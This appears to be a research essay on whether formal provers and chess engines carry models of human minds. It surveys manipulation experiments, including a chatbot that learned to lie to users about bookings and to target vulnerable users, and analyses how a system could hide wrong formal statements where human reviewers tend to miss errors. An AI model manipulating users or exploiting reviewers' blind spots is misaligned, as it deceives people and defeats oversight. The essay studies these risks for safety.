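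The objection about format looks right, because small clues add up quickly. Suppose each problem in a training set is only 1% more likely to appear if humans wrote the set than if octopuses did. If the problems are independent, a million of them multiply the odds of human authorship by 1.01^1,000,000, which is about 14,000 bits of evidence. Ten bits would be enough to overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. AlphaProof started from about a million problems written by people, so its training data fails the octopus test by an enormous margin. A network might never draw the inference, though, since Lean doesn't reward it for identifying who wrote the problems. Minimo comes much closer to passing, since octopuses would presumably have arithmetic, though perhaps not the same formal language for it.

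Even a strong prover that passed the octopus test would estimate how much search each problem needs, and that estimate would correlate with how often human students fail. The octopuses' own prover would contain the same signal, which would predict human students equally well. A prover can therefore pass the test, which rules out learning from people, and still contain something that predicts them. Every competent prover fails the "no information" standard if it is taken literally, because a difficulty signal is enough to violate it.

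The same signal can meet the "no model" standard, as it does in the teaching example, where the cost prover had no way to represent what students had learned. But experiments on steering people show that a system can have this capacity without a model of minds.

### What manipulation needs

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves, from manipulation, which deliberately gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. To manipulate people reliably, a system needs a way to reach them, some way to predict how they will respond, an objective that rewards certain responses, and either feedback or planning to find the outputs that produce those responses.

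In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built systems that had all of these. In their first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against this simulated player. The adversary set in advance which squares would carry a reward on each turn, and scored whenever the player picked a particular target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't succeed just by rewarding the target more often.

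When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. Much of the adversary's success came from its tendency to assign the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, instead of a network fitted to people. This adversary got the simulated human player to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human data. Measured from a 50% baseline, it achieved about 30% of the effect (8.1 points out of 26.4) with no human data of its own. What it learned about how a generic learner responds to rewards partly carried over to people, much as the shared part of difficulty, s_i, carries over from machines to students. But this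 comparison used simulated people, and the algorithm's settings came from earlier work on the same game, so the adversary may not have been entirely free of human influence.

Their second experiment bears more directly on the "no model" standard. People saw 350 shapes in a row and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. This time the adversary chose only the order of the shapes and got no information about how the person was responding. It had trained against a network fitted to data from 770 other people. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

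That's a modest effect, but the adversary had very little to work with. When it played, its only inputs were the position in the sequence and how many shapes of each kind it had used. It relied on a pattern in when people in general tend to slip, which is a population regularity. It had no variable for what anybody knew or believed, and it still caused about 23% more errors. (Chess engines that give a weaker player the advantage of an extra piece raise a similar question.)

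The third experiment was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, a person could send some of their money to the adversary, the amount tripled on the way, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, returned generous amounts early on, then cut them, and gave back nothing in the last round. Another, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. The researchers trained both adversaries against the same network fitted to human play, so the same predictions about people could be used to exploit them or to treat them fairly, depending on the objective.

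A later study along these lines, *Learning to Lie* (2025), tested an AI assistant that advised teams of people. It behaved well for 10 rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for the next 15. Across 25 teams, average scores fell below what the first 10 rounds would have predicted. The assistant did more damage when it used a model fitted to data by machine learning than when it used a cognitive model inspired by earlier research. Each version was tested on only 12 or 13 teams, so that difference might not replicate, but it's another hint that an attacker doesn't need a good theory of minds.

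A system can sometimes affect people without predicting anything about them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes computed to fool machine-learning models also shift how people classify the images, though far less. This happens because people and the models share some sensitivities.

### When feedback does the work of prediction

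Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted their model of people, then trained the adversary. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did not fit a separate model of people. They repeatedly updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In the four settings, the users wanted therapy-like conversation, help with a booking, advice on whether to do something harmful, or answers to political questions.

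Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to manipulate users wherever that earned better ratings, though nobody had told it to. It encouraged therapy users who wanted to harm themselves or others, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from signs of their character in the conversation, and behaved properly with everyone else. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

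The attempted remedies did not reliably stop the harmful behaviour, which persisted even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of making them instead.

These results depend on simulated users, and the model had already learned a great deal about people from human text. They show how quickly an objective and a source of feedback can turn that knowledge into targeted manipulation, but not that a system without the knowledge would learn to manipulate people as easily. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general and can't target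 individuals.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a company improved its chat models in production, provides some evidence from real users. It found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. The model also learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions, because people tend to rate the final answer rather than the questions that led to it. The developers concluded that they shouldn't train directly on such predictions, and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

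Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so knowing that a system tries to manipulate people evidently isn't enough to know whether it succeeds. The results also differed between topics and countries.

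It's also unclear how much a persuader gains from knowing about the individual. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting results. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation made only a small difference and that the number of facts the model offered mattered more. If the later result is right, persuasion depends mostly on general knowledge of what moves people, and it is less reassuring that a system has only population regularities.

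### What a prover has and lacks

The table compares a formal prover with two of the systems that did steer people, or simulated people.

| | Channel to people | Prediction of responses | Objective | Feedback or planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary in the squares game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | which choices pay | network fitted to 484 people | share of target choices | reinforcement learning against that network |
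| Chatbot (Williams and colleagues) | conversation | knowledge from human text, refined in training | simulated users' ratings | repeated rounds of ratings |
| Formal prover | statements and proofs that people read | at most, average failure rates | acceptance by Lean | search over proof steps |

The prover does have a channel to people, because they read some of its output. Developers could narrow that channel to one bit per theorem by publishing only whether Lean accepted the proof, but mathematicians would lose most of what they want from a proof.

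Most manipulation requires predicting how a person will respond to different things a system could say. A difficulty signal estimates how hard people find a problem, so it can't indicate whether a user will believe an excuse or whether an overseer will approve a request for more computing power.

The prover's reward depends only on Lean, so its objective doesn't involve people either. Its search is a form of planning, and a very powerful one in a strong prover, but it plans over proof steps, not over what readers will think of them.

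Someone might later supply the missing ingredients, for example by putting the prover inside a chat product and training it on users' ratings. The difficulty signal would then give it a small head start at most. Even counting words ranks problems fairly well, so any system that received students' results could soon reconstruct the ranking. Nearly all of the new danger would come from the conversations and the ratings, so removing the signal beforehand would barely reduce it.

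Premise 4 is too strong as stated. A prover could contain a crude model of human minds without any objective, feedback or suitable channel for using it. A cautious developer might still want to remove the model, since the other three are easy to add. But rejecting premise 4 doesn't make the prover safe, because the adversary that chose the order of the shapes steered people using only a pattern that holds across a population.

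### Where human checkers are likely to err

Problem difficulty is what an attacker would want to know in one situation, when people check what a formal statement means. A signal that indicates which statements they find hard may also indicate where they are likely to miss a mistake. The signal doesn't need to predict anything else about them, because only their response to the statement matters here.

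Suppose reviewers read 1,000 formal statements, ten of which are wrong. On average, they miss half the errors in the hardest 100 statements and 5% of those in the other 900. If the errors fall at random, about one will be among the hard statements and nine among the rest, so the reviewers will miss about one (0.5 + 0.45). If all ten are among the hard statements, they will miss about five. Only the placement of the errors differs, and a ranking of the statements by difficulty is enough to choose where to put them, even if that ranking is only a task statistic.

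A system would need two things to exploit this deliberately: a goal that a false statement would serve, and some influence over the content of the statements. A prover that gets its statements from people and is rewarded only for proofs has neither. The risk is greater when the system also translates informal mathematics into Lean or proposes its own definitions and lemmas, because people then have to check the meaning of what it wrote.

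Errors could also collect in the hard statements without any such objective. In the example with random errors, only one error in ten is in a hard statement before review, but hard statements contain more than half of the errors that survive it (0.5 out of 0.95). If developers train the next version on the approved statements, they reward it for the errors that people missed. Kumar and Garrabrant described the same pressure on audits, but here human approval is part of training. A system that already had a signal for human difficulty might learn the pattern sooner.

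It isn't clear how well a difficulty signal would predict reviewers' mistakes, because solving a problem and checking its formal statement are different tasks. Fermat's Last Theorem took centuries to prove, but its statement is short and fairly easy to check. The formal version of a trivial exercise can be wrong because of a convention about division by zero. Measures such as the statement's length or the number of unfamiliar definitions in it might predict reviewers' mistakes better than students' failure rate on the problem.

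Overseers can use the same information. If a probe can read the signal, they can send the statements it ranks as hardest to extra reviewers, or compare independent translations of them. In the worst case above, a second reviewer who also missed half of the errors, independently of the first, would cut the expected number of missed errors from 5 to 2.5 by reading only a hundred statements. In practice, two reviewers would probably tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. A check that doesn't depend on human attention, like the one the Lean community ran on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, would help more.

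## Chess engines that exploit human weakness

Chess resembles formal mathematics in that fixed rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a program can master it without seeing any human games. But a chess engine plays against an opponent, so it can gain from the opponent's mistakes. Since 2023, developers have deliberately built engines that exploit human mistakes. They added information about people in small steps, so their work gives some idea of how little of it an engine needs to do this.

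### What Leela learns from self-play

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the "Zero" means that it starts with no knowledge beyond the rules and learns from games that are random at first. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a neural network guides a search that plays games against itself, and the network then trains to predict which moves the search chose and how the games ended. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

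Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains how the search uses the network. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and the chances W, D and L of a win, draw and loss. In the simplest version, the search combines these chances into one value,

Q = W − L.

It then explores possible continuations, at each point following the move with the highest

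Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N),

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is how often the search has tried it, N_total is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. After a set number of visits, or "nodes", Leela plays the move it has tried most often.

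Estimating the chances of a win, draw and loss separately distinguishes positions that a single value would treat as equal. A position with a 5% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing has Q = 0, and so does one with a 40% chance of each. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a drawn championship game in which the engine Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances until move 50. In another drawn game, Leela put nearly all the probability on a draw from early on. These estimates come from games between copies of Leela, so they are a task statistic and contain no information about people.

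### One number for the opponent

In 2023, the developers added a setting called Contempt, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes. The user enters how many rating points separate the two players, and the engine rescales W, D and L to suit. (On the usual rating scale, a player who is 200 points stronger scores about 75%.)

A simple rating model shows why this changes the engine's choices. In a forum thread started by Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, one participant set it out as

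W = f(b − e), L = f(−b − e), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

Here b is one side's advantage in rating points and e measures how likely a draw is. Leela's own formula has more parts, but the simple model is enough for an example. A gap of 250 points adds 250 to b, which multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(250/400), or about 4.2, and divides the odds of losing by the same amount. Suppose Leela can choose between a quiet position and a sharp one:

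| | Win / draw / loss, equal players | Q | Win / draw / loss, 250-point gap | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet position | 5% / 90% / 5% | 0.00 | 18% / 81% / 1% | 0.17 |
| Sharp position | 35% / 25% / 40% | −0.05 | 69% / 17% / 14% | 0.56 |

The quiet position is slightly better against an equal, but the sharp one is much better against the weaker player, so the engine steers toward it. The engine has only an estimate of how much can still go wrong, learned from self-play, and a number for how much more often things will go wrong for the other side. It has no information about which mistake the opponent will make. The number, a gap in strength chosen in steps of 50 between 0 and 1,000, carries fewer than five bits of information.

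The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used Contempt to look for surprising openings. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, he points out that Contempt assumes one should play more wildly against weaker opponents. That isn't always true, because the best approach depends on each player's strengths. The setting also leaves the policy unchanged and works only through the search, so the developers recommend at least 10,000 nodes.

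Contempt became useful for games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. The published settings for knight odds are a calibration rating of 2700 and a Contempt of 250. The calibration rating is the strength of the stronger player, from which the program estimates how accurately both sides will play, so together the two numbers describe a 2700-rated player facing one rated 2450. (Sadler reports that a bug in early versions roughly doubled Contempt below 2800, so the 250 may have acted more like 500.)

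The Contempt settings weren't careful measurements of any player, since the best settings for larger handicaps hardly differed from those for knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* concludes that, whatever the handicap, the setting mainly needs to produce a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges of pieces. An engine that is a knight down should avoid exchanges against almost any weaker player, because each exchange brings the game closer to an ending in which the opponent's extra knight wins easily.

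The method broke down when too many pieces were missing. Leela still played reasonably well with a rook and a knight removed, but poorly without a bishop. The developers write that the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence", because it neglected the pawn weaknesses that a missing bishop leaves behind. This was a gap in Leela's knowledge of chess, since its training games had all started with a full set of pieces. Changing the rating gap could not fix that.

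### Training against imitations of people

The developers next trained a network for odds games. They had Leela with Contempt play at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play, then fine-tuned the network on these games (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs and tunes the bots, writes that each network has used between 100,000 and 500,000 games and that the first imitators included networks from the Maia project, which trains on games between people.

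Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explains in Kaufman's thread that the two sides never swap colours in these games so that the network learns to play at a disadvantage with one colour and like a human with the other. During a search, it can then look for positions where a human is likely to miss the right move. The network therefore gets human data indirectly, through engines that imitate people.

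The developers say that with this network they no longer need Contempt "to capture potential difficulties in a position". The network also needs fewer nodes to find reasonable moves and plays better with several pieces missing. Kaufman calls the dedicated networks much stronger than Leela with Contempt alone.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from imitating humans, because the same training also taught the network what chess looks like with a piece missing, which was where Contempt had failed. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning a second network on odds games against an equally weak engine that doesn't play like a person. Without that test, the evidence fits the view that imitation helps more than a rating gap but doesn't establish it.

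Even so, the specialised Leela network scored 83% of the points in an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each player had 15 minutes per game, plus 10 seconds per move. The best earlier engine at this speed, Komodo Dragon, had scored 33% in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

In March 2026, Kaufman reported a harder challenge in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela gave up its queen for a knight, and the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games would receive $300. At the original speed of three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. More than 400 games later, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with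 a total score of 20 to 14. Nobody else made an even score at that speed.

Leela often aimed for closed positions, where the side with the queen could hardly make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second per move made a considerable difference. Xiong said he had benefited from many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bots. He could learn the engine's habits, while the engine had no information about his.

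### A shallow search as a stand-in for the opponent

More computing power can make a chess engine worse at odds games, in which it starts with less material than its opponent. Ordinary search treats the opponent as equally skilled, so as the search deepens, the engine finds the correct reply to every trap and stops setting them. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured this at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, Leela's win percentage rose from 23% at 100 nodes to 35% at 800, then fell to 25% at 20,000.

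Joshi's remedy changes only how the search treats the opponent's replies. After a small number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search records how often it has tried each reply and uses those proportions from then on. Suppose that after five visits the search has tried a natural mistake four times and the correct reply once. The mistake is worth +0.6 to Leela and the correct reply −0.8. An ordinary search would go on to concentrate on the correct reply, so the value of the trap would fall towards −0.8. With frozen proportions, it stays at

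0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.32,

and Leela prefers the trap to a level position worth 0.

With this change, the win percentage was 58% at 800 nodes and 82% at 20,000. The Leela bots also gained about 150 rating points against people online. Greater strength can't explain the comparison at 20,000 nodes, because both versions had the same handicap, opponent and number of nodes. But the opponent was the same throughout and may well have been another engine, so the win percentages don't measure how well the change exploits people in particular.

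The rule contains no human data. It estimates what the opponent will play from Leela's initial evaluation of the moves, so an engine can search for other players' weaknesses by looking for its own. This resembles the prover that estimates how hard a problem would be for a solver with fewer tools. In one of Joshi's examples from ordinary chess, the network rated a position as level when deeper search put it at −0.82, and the new search led the engine into it. In a quick scan, Joshi also found that games between two copies of the engine had 20 to 30 times as many "interesting" positions at low settings of the rule.

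But the online bots also use networks that learned to imitate human replies, so their 150-point gain comes from the rule and the human data together. It is unclear how much a network trained only by self-play would gain against people. The developers have since divided the nodes between frozen and ordinary search, because the engine otherwise blundered too often.

### How much of this is plain superiority

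Leela is far stronger than any human, and a much stronger player can win at odds without exploiting any particular weakness. Comparing slow games with blitz games makes this easier to see. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports slow games played at rook odds in November 2025. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz games at the same odds against top grandmasters.

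The usual estimate is that people play about 500 rating points better at the slow speed than in blitz. The gap here was almost 600, which Kaufman takes as a sign that thinking time matters more in odds games. The comparison is rough because the slow games were against a different group of players, many of them young and probably underrated. But if most of the gap comes from people playing better when they have time, then much of what Leela exploits in blitz is the shortage of time, and it takes little understanding of the human mind to know that people miscalculate when they have two seconds.

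The Jerusalem games also showed a weakness of using a fixed setting. Relative to its opponents' ratings, Leela did better against titled players (2417) than against the whole field. Kaufman explains that the bots always treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so they accept early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take these draws, but a system that modelled each opponent would have played on against them.

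### Predicting what people will play

The Maia project tries to predict human moves rather than win games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks like Leela's on games between people on the chess site Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The networks predicted moves without search, because even a little search made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

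The best Maia networks predicted about 53% of moves, compared with at most 46% for any version of Leela and between 33% and 41% for Stockfish. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. By contrast, one version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Limiting how deep Stockfish searches makes it play worse, but not like a weaker human. The strongest version of Stockfish was the best at predicting even weak players' moves. So a machine can fail as often as people do without failing in the same places, and a formal prover with a smaller search budget might be an equally poor imitation of a student.

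*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine original Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Averaged over three levels of skill, it predicted 53.3% of moves on a new test set, compared with 44.5% for the best version of Leela and 40.4% for the best version of Stockfish. Its predictions are also more coherent across ratings than those of the original networks. One would expect the chance of the correct move in a given position to rise steadily with the player's rating. Maia-2's predictions did this in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

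Engines trained without human data also predicted human moves well. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that a player has more than 30 legal moves on average, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Leela beat that baseline by 41 percentage points, roughly four fifths of Maia-2's 50, and the human data accounts for the remaining fifth. Much of Leela's agreement with human players is on obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece, which any competent player would make. These moves correspond to the part of difficulty that people and machines share.

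Some of that remainder is habit rather than weakness. *Modeling the Centaur* checked Maia's moves for biases that earlier authors had described in human players, such as following rules of thumb taught in chess clubs. Maia seemed to show most of them. One exception was a reluctance to move pieces backwards, which Maia didn't show when compared with Leela.

The newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves on another test set, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Monroe and colleagues, who built it, found that it did substantially better when it could see the previous seven positions as well as the current one. In principle, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, so earlier positions should mostly help by revealing the players' plans. They may also help the model analyze the position itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur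 and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the opponent's last move can help a network spot the current threats.

Maia-2 falls between a population regularity and a model of human minds. Its predictions change sensibly when the rating changes, even for pairings of ratings that rarely occur. But the rating reduces everything a player knows to one number. If a particular 1300-rated player spent the weekend studying rook endings, Maia-2 has no way to take that into account and predict which mistakes will disappear.

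Later work moves closer to modelling individual players. *Chessformer* reviews earlier studies that identified players from a few of their games and fine-tuned Maia networks to better predict particular people. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, which replaces Maia-2's input for a rating band with a list of numbers for one person. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia4All can fit this list from as few as 20 games. *Amadeus* (2026) simulates games between models of different people and compares them with real games between the same people that were excluded from the training data.

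A fitted list of numbers may describe a player's habits very well without separating what they know from what they like. The method would detect what a player studied over the weekend only after they had used it in new games. Even so, such a list is much more specific than anything in a difficulty signal, and the data came from people playing ordinary games online.

### Difficult positions and difficult puzzles

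McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, a network given only the board was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time on their clocks and an engine's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from the position, although the network needed human games to learn which positions lead to blunders. Another network predicted, with 76.9% accuracy, whether more than a tenth of players would blunder in a given common position.

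Chess puzzles offer a more direct measure of human difficulty. Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were an opponent playing against the people who try it, the same method that produced the Codeforces labels in Easy2Hard-Bench. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) finds that these ratings also correlate with how often language models solve the puzzles.

Miłosz and Kapusta (2024), in *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers*, trained a network called GlickFormer to predict the ratings of 4.2 million Lichess puzzles. It receives the solution along with the starting position and came 11th in a competition on the task. They describe it as modelling how humans perceive and solve tactical patterns, but a network could do fairly well without modelling this, by estimating how long and how surprising the solution is.

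Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela's network looks ahead at future moves without an external search, so they needed puzzles too hard for simple rules of thumb. They deliberately selected these without using human ratings. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave even one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained after all the filters.

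They explain that this measures what is hard for neural networks and "avoids potential human idiosyncrasies". It would also work in a domain with no human ratings. But the choice changed which puzzles counted as hard. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the solver's first move, often because the solver had sacrificed a piece there. Many people also find sacrifices hard to see, so a measure based only on machines may still pick out some of the moves that humans tend to miss.

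### What would make a prover comparable

Contempt requires very little information about people because the rest of the system is already in place. Self-play gives Leela an estimate of how much can go wrong in each position, search lets it plan, and the rules reward it when the opponent fails. Leela then needs only a rating gap to use that estimate, a statistic about the task, to exploit people.

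A prover's reward depends only on whether Lean accepts its proof, so even a perfect record of human failures would not increase that reward. The comparison with chess engines would hold only if the prover gained from a person's mistake, as it could if people reviewed formal statements it had written.

Suppose a system translates informal problems into Lean and then proves them, and it gets a reward of 1 if a reviewer approves the statement and Lean accepts the proof. It has a correct translation that it can prove 20% of the time and a subtly wrong one that it can prove 90% of the time. Every reviewer approves the correct translation 95% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. A careful reviewer approves the wrong one only 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a less careful reviewer, who approves it 40% of the time, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.4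 = 0.36.

A single number for the reviewer's skill now changes which translation the system should submit, just as Contempt changed the choice between the quiet and the sharp position. Data on which errors reviewers had missed would help the system more, as imitation games seem to have helped the odds networks.

Even then, the prover's influence would be limited to what reviewers approve, much as Leela's is limited to the game. The queen-for-knight games are no evidence that Leela could persuade Jeffery Xiong of anything. Leela's advantage also depends on people answering a long series of moves under time pressure, while a reviewer can usually take another day or ask a colleague.

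A prover would be a worse stand-in for a person than Leela is. Leela and its opponent are both choosing chess moves, so a move that looks good after a shallow search may well tempt a human. But a reviewer has to notice that a condition is missing, or that a definition treats division by zero unexpectedly. A prover that searches less will find fewer proofs, but it won't misread definitions as a tired reviewer does. It would probably need data from actual reviews to predict those mistakes.

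## Experiments that would tell a task statistic from a model of human minds

Leela could exploit weaker players using little more information than a rating gap. How close a prover is to being able to do the same depends on what its difficulty signal contains, and six proposed tests together would narrow that down. Nobody appears to have run any of them on a formal prover, but each borrows from methods researchers have used elsewhere.

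The tests all use a trained prover, several hundred problems stated in Lean, and the failure rates of students who tried to prove the same statements. Contest results aren't a close enough substitute, because the Lean versions usually give away the answer. A linear probe fitted to some of the problems predicts the students' failure rates on the rest.

### Baselines and control tasks

Before interpreting the probe's score, the researcher should test much simpler predictors. On AMC problems, a formula based on word frequencies reached 0.72. The equivalent for Lean would count the symbols and library names in each statement. Other predictors could use only the topic, or only the contest and the problem's position in it.

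An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is another useful baseline. Its activations are still a scrambled version of the input, so a probe can extract some information from them. In Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela's network, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the trained network and 15% from an untrained one, so most of the score came from what the network had learned.

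A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can only memorise the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

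Mathematics problems need a different control, because each one occurs only once and a memorised label is no help with a new problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one that would fit. The study's probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control trains new probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their shuffled counterparts. For a prover, the researcher would shuffle failure rates among problems with the same contest and problem number. If a probe trained on the shuffled rates does as well as the original, the original was only detecting where the problem came from.

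A signal of any of the three grades should beat these baselines, so this test can't distinguish the grades. It shows only whether the signal deserves further work. Failing it isn't conclusive either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, low selectivity means one can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74% of a control task's random labels right. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other experiments indicated the opposite.

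### Removing machine difficulty

Call the probe's output S, human difficulty H and machine difficulty M. The partial correlation estimates how well S and H still agree among problems that are equally hard for the machine:

r(S, H given M) = (r_SH − r_SM × r_HM) / √((1 − r_SM²)(1 − r_HM²)).

As an invented example, suppose the signal correlates 0.85 with human difficulty and 0.75 with machine difficulty, and human and machine difficulty correlate 0.70 with each other. The numerator is 0.85 − 0.525 = 0.325, the denominator is 0.472, and the partial correlation is 0.69, so machine difficulty is far from explaining the signal's correlation with human difficulty. If the signal instead correlates 0.70 with human difficulty and 0.95 with machine difficulty, the partial correlation is 0.035 / 0.223, or 0.16. This signal is nearly a copy of machine difficulty, and any such copy would correlate about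 0.70 with human difficulty because machine difficulty does.

If the signal is a task statistic, almost none of it should remain once M captures the work any solver would have to do. If it is a population regularity or a model of human minds, some should remain, but the amount doesn't indicate which of the two it is.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) applied the same formula to the times that people and a network took to classify 10,000 images. The rank correlation between them was 0.299. It fell to 0.260 after controlling for how often people classified each image correctly, so image difficulty explained little of the agreement.

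The researcher could average M over several provers so that it doesn't reflect one machine's peculiarities. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) does something similar for models that read images. It measures shared difficulty by the other models' average accuracy, then tests whether a model's predictions about itself match its departures from that average. The study compared models on only 11 categories of question, and in one analysis the partial correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 depending on the examples used. A test on provers would need far more items.

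Errors in measuring M can make a pure task statistic look like a model of human minds. Suppose the signal is a perfect copy of the prover's true difficulty, which correlates 0.70 with human difficulty. The researcher makes only a few attempts per problem, so the measured difficulty correlates 0.80 with the true one. Then r_SM is 0.80, r_HM is 0.56, and the partial correlation between the signal and human difficulty, controlling for M, is 0.51 when it should be zero. More attempts or a finer measure than success or failure would help. For Minimo, for example, Poesia and colleagues used the log probability of the proof, which they found correlates with how long the search takes.

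Proof length is an imperfect substitute, though it requires no attempts at all. *RLMEval* (2025), a benchmark built from research-level Lean projects, treats it as an indicator of difficulty for both people and provers. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) gave `aesop`, an automatic Lean tactic, 60 seconds on each of a set of Mathlib theorems. Proof length alone ranked a failed theorem above a solved one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but success also depended strongly on whether the Mathlib proof was classical or constructive. Because people wrote the Mathlib proofs, controlling for their length might also remove some of the human signal.

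The machines also have to resemble the prover. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation, on most of its datasets, between what language models find hard and several human-based measures of difficulty. If r_HM is near zero, controlling for M removes almost nothing, and even a task statistic would be mistaken for knowledge of humans. Conversely, a prover trained on contest problems may have come to find the same things hard as contest students do. Controlling for how hard it finds each problem would then hide the knowledge of humans that the researcher is looking for.

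### Provers trained from axioms

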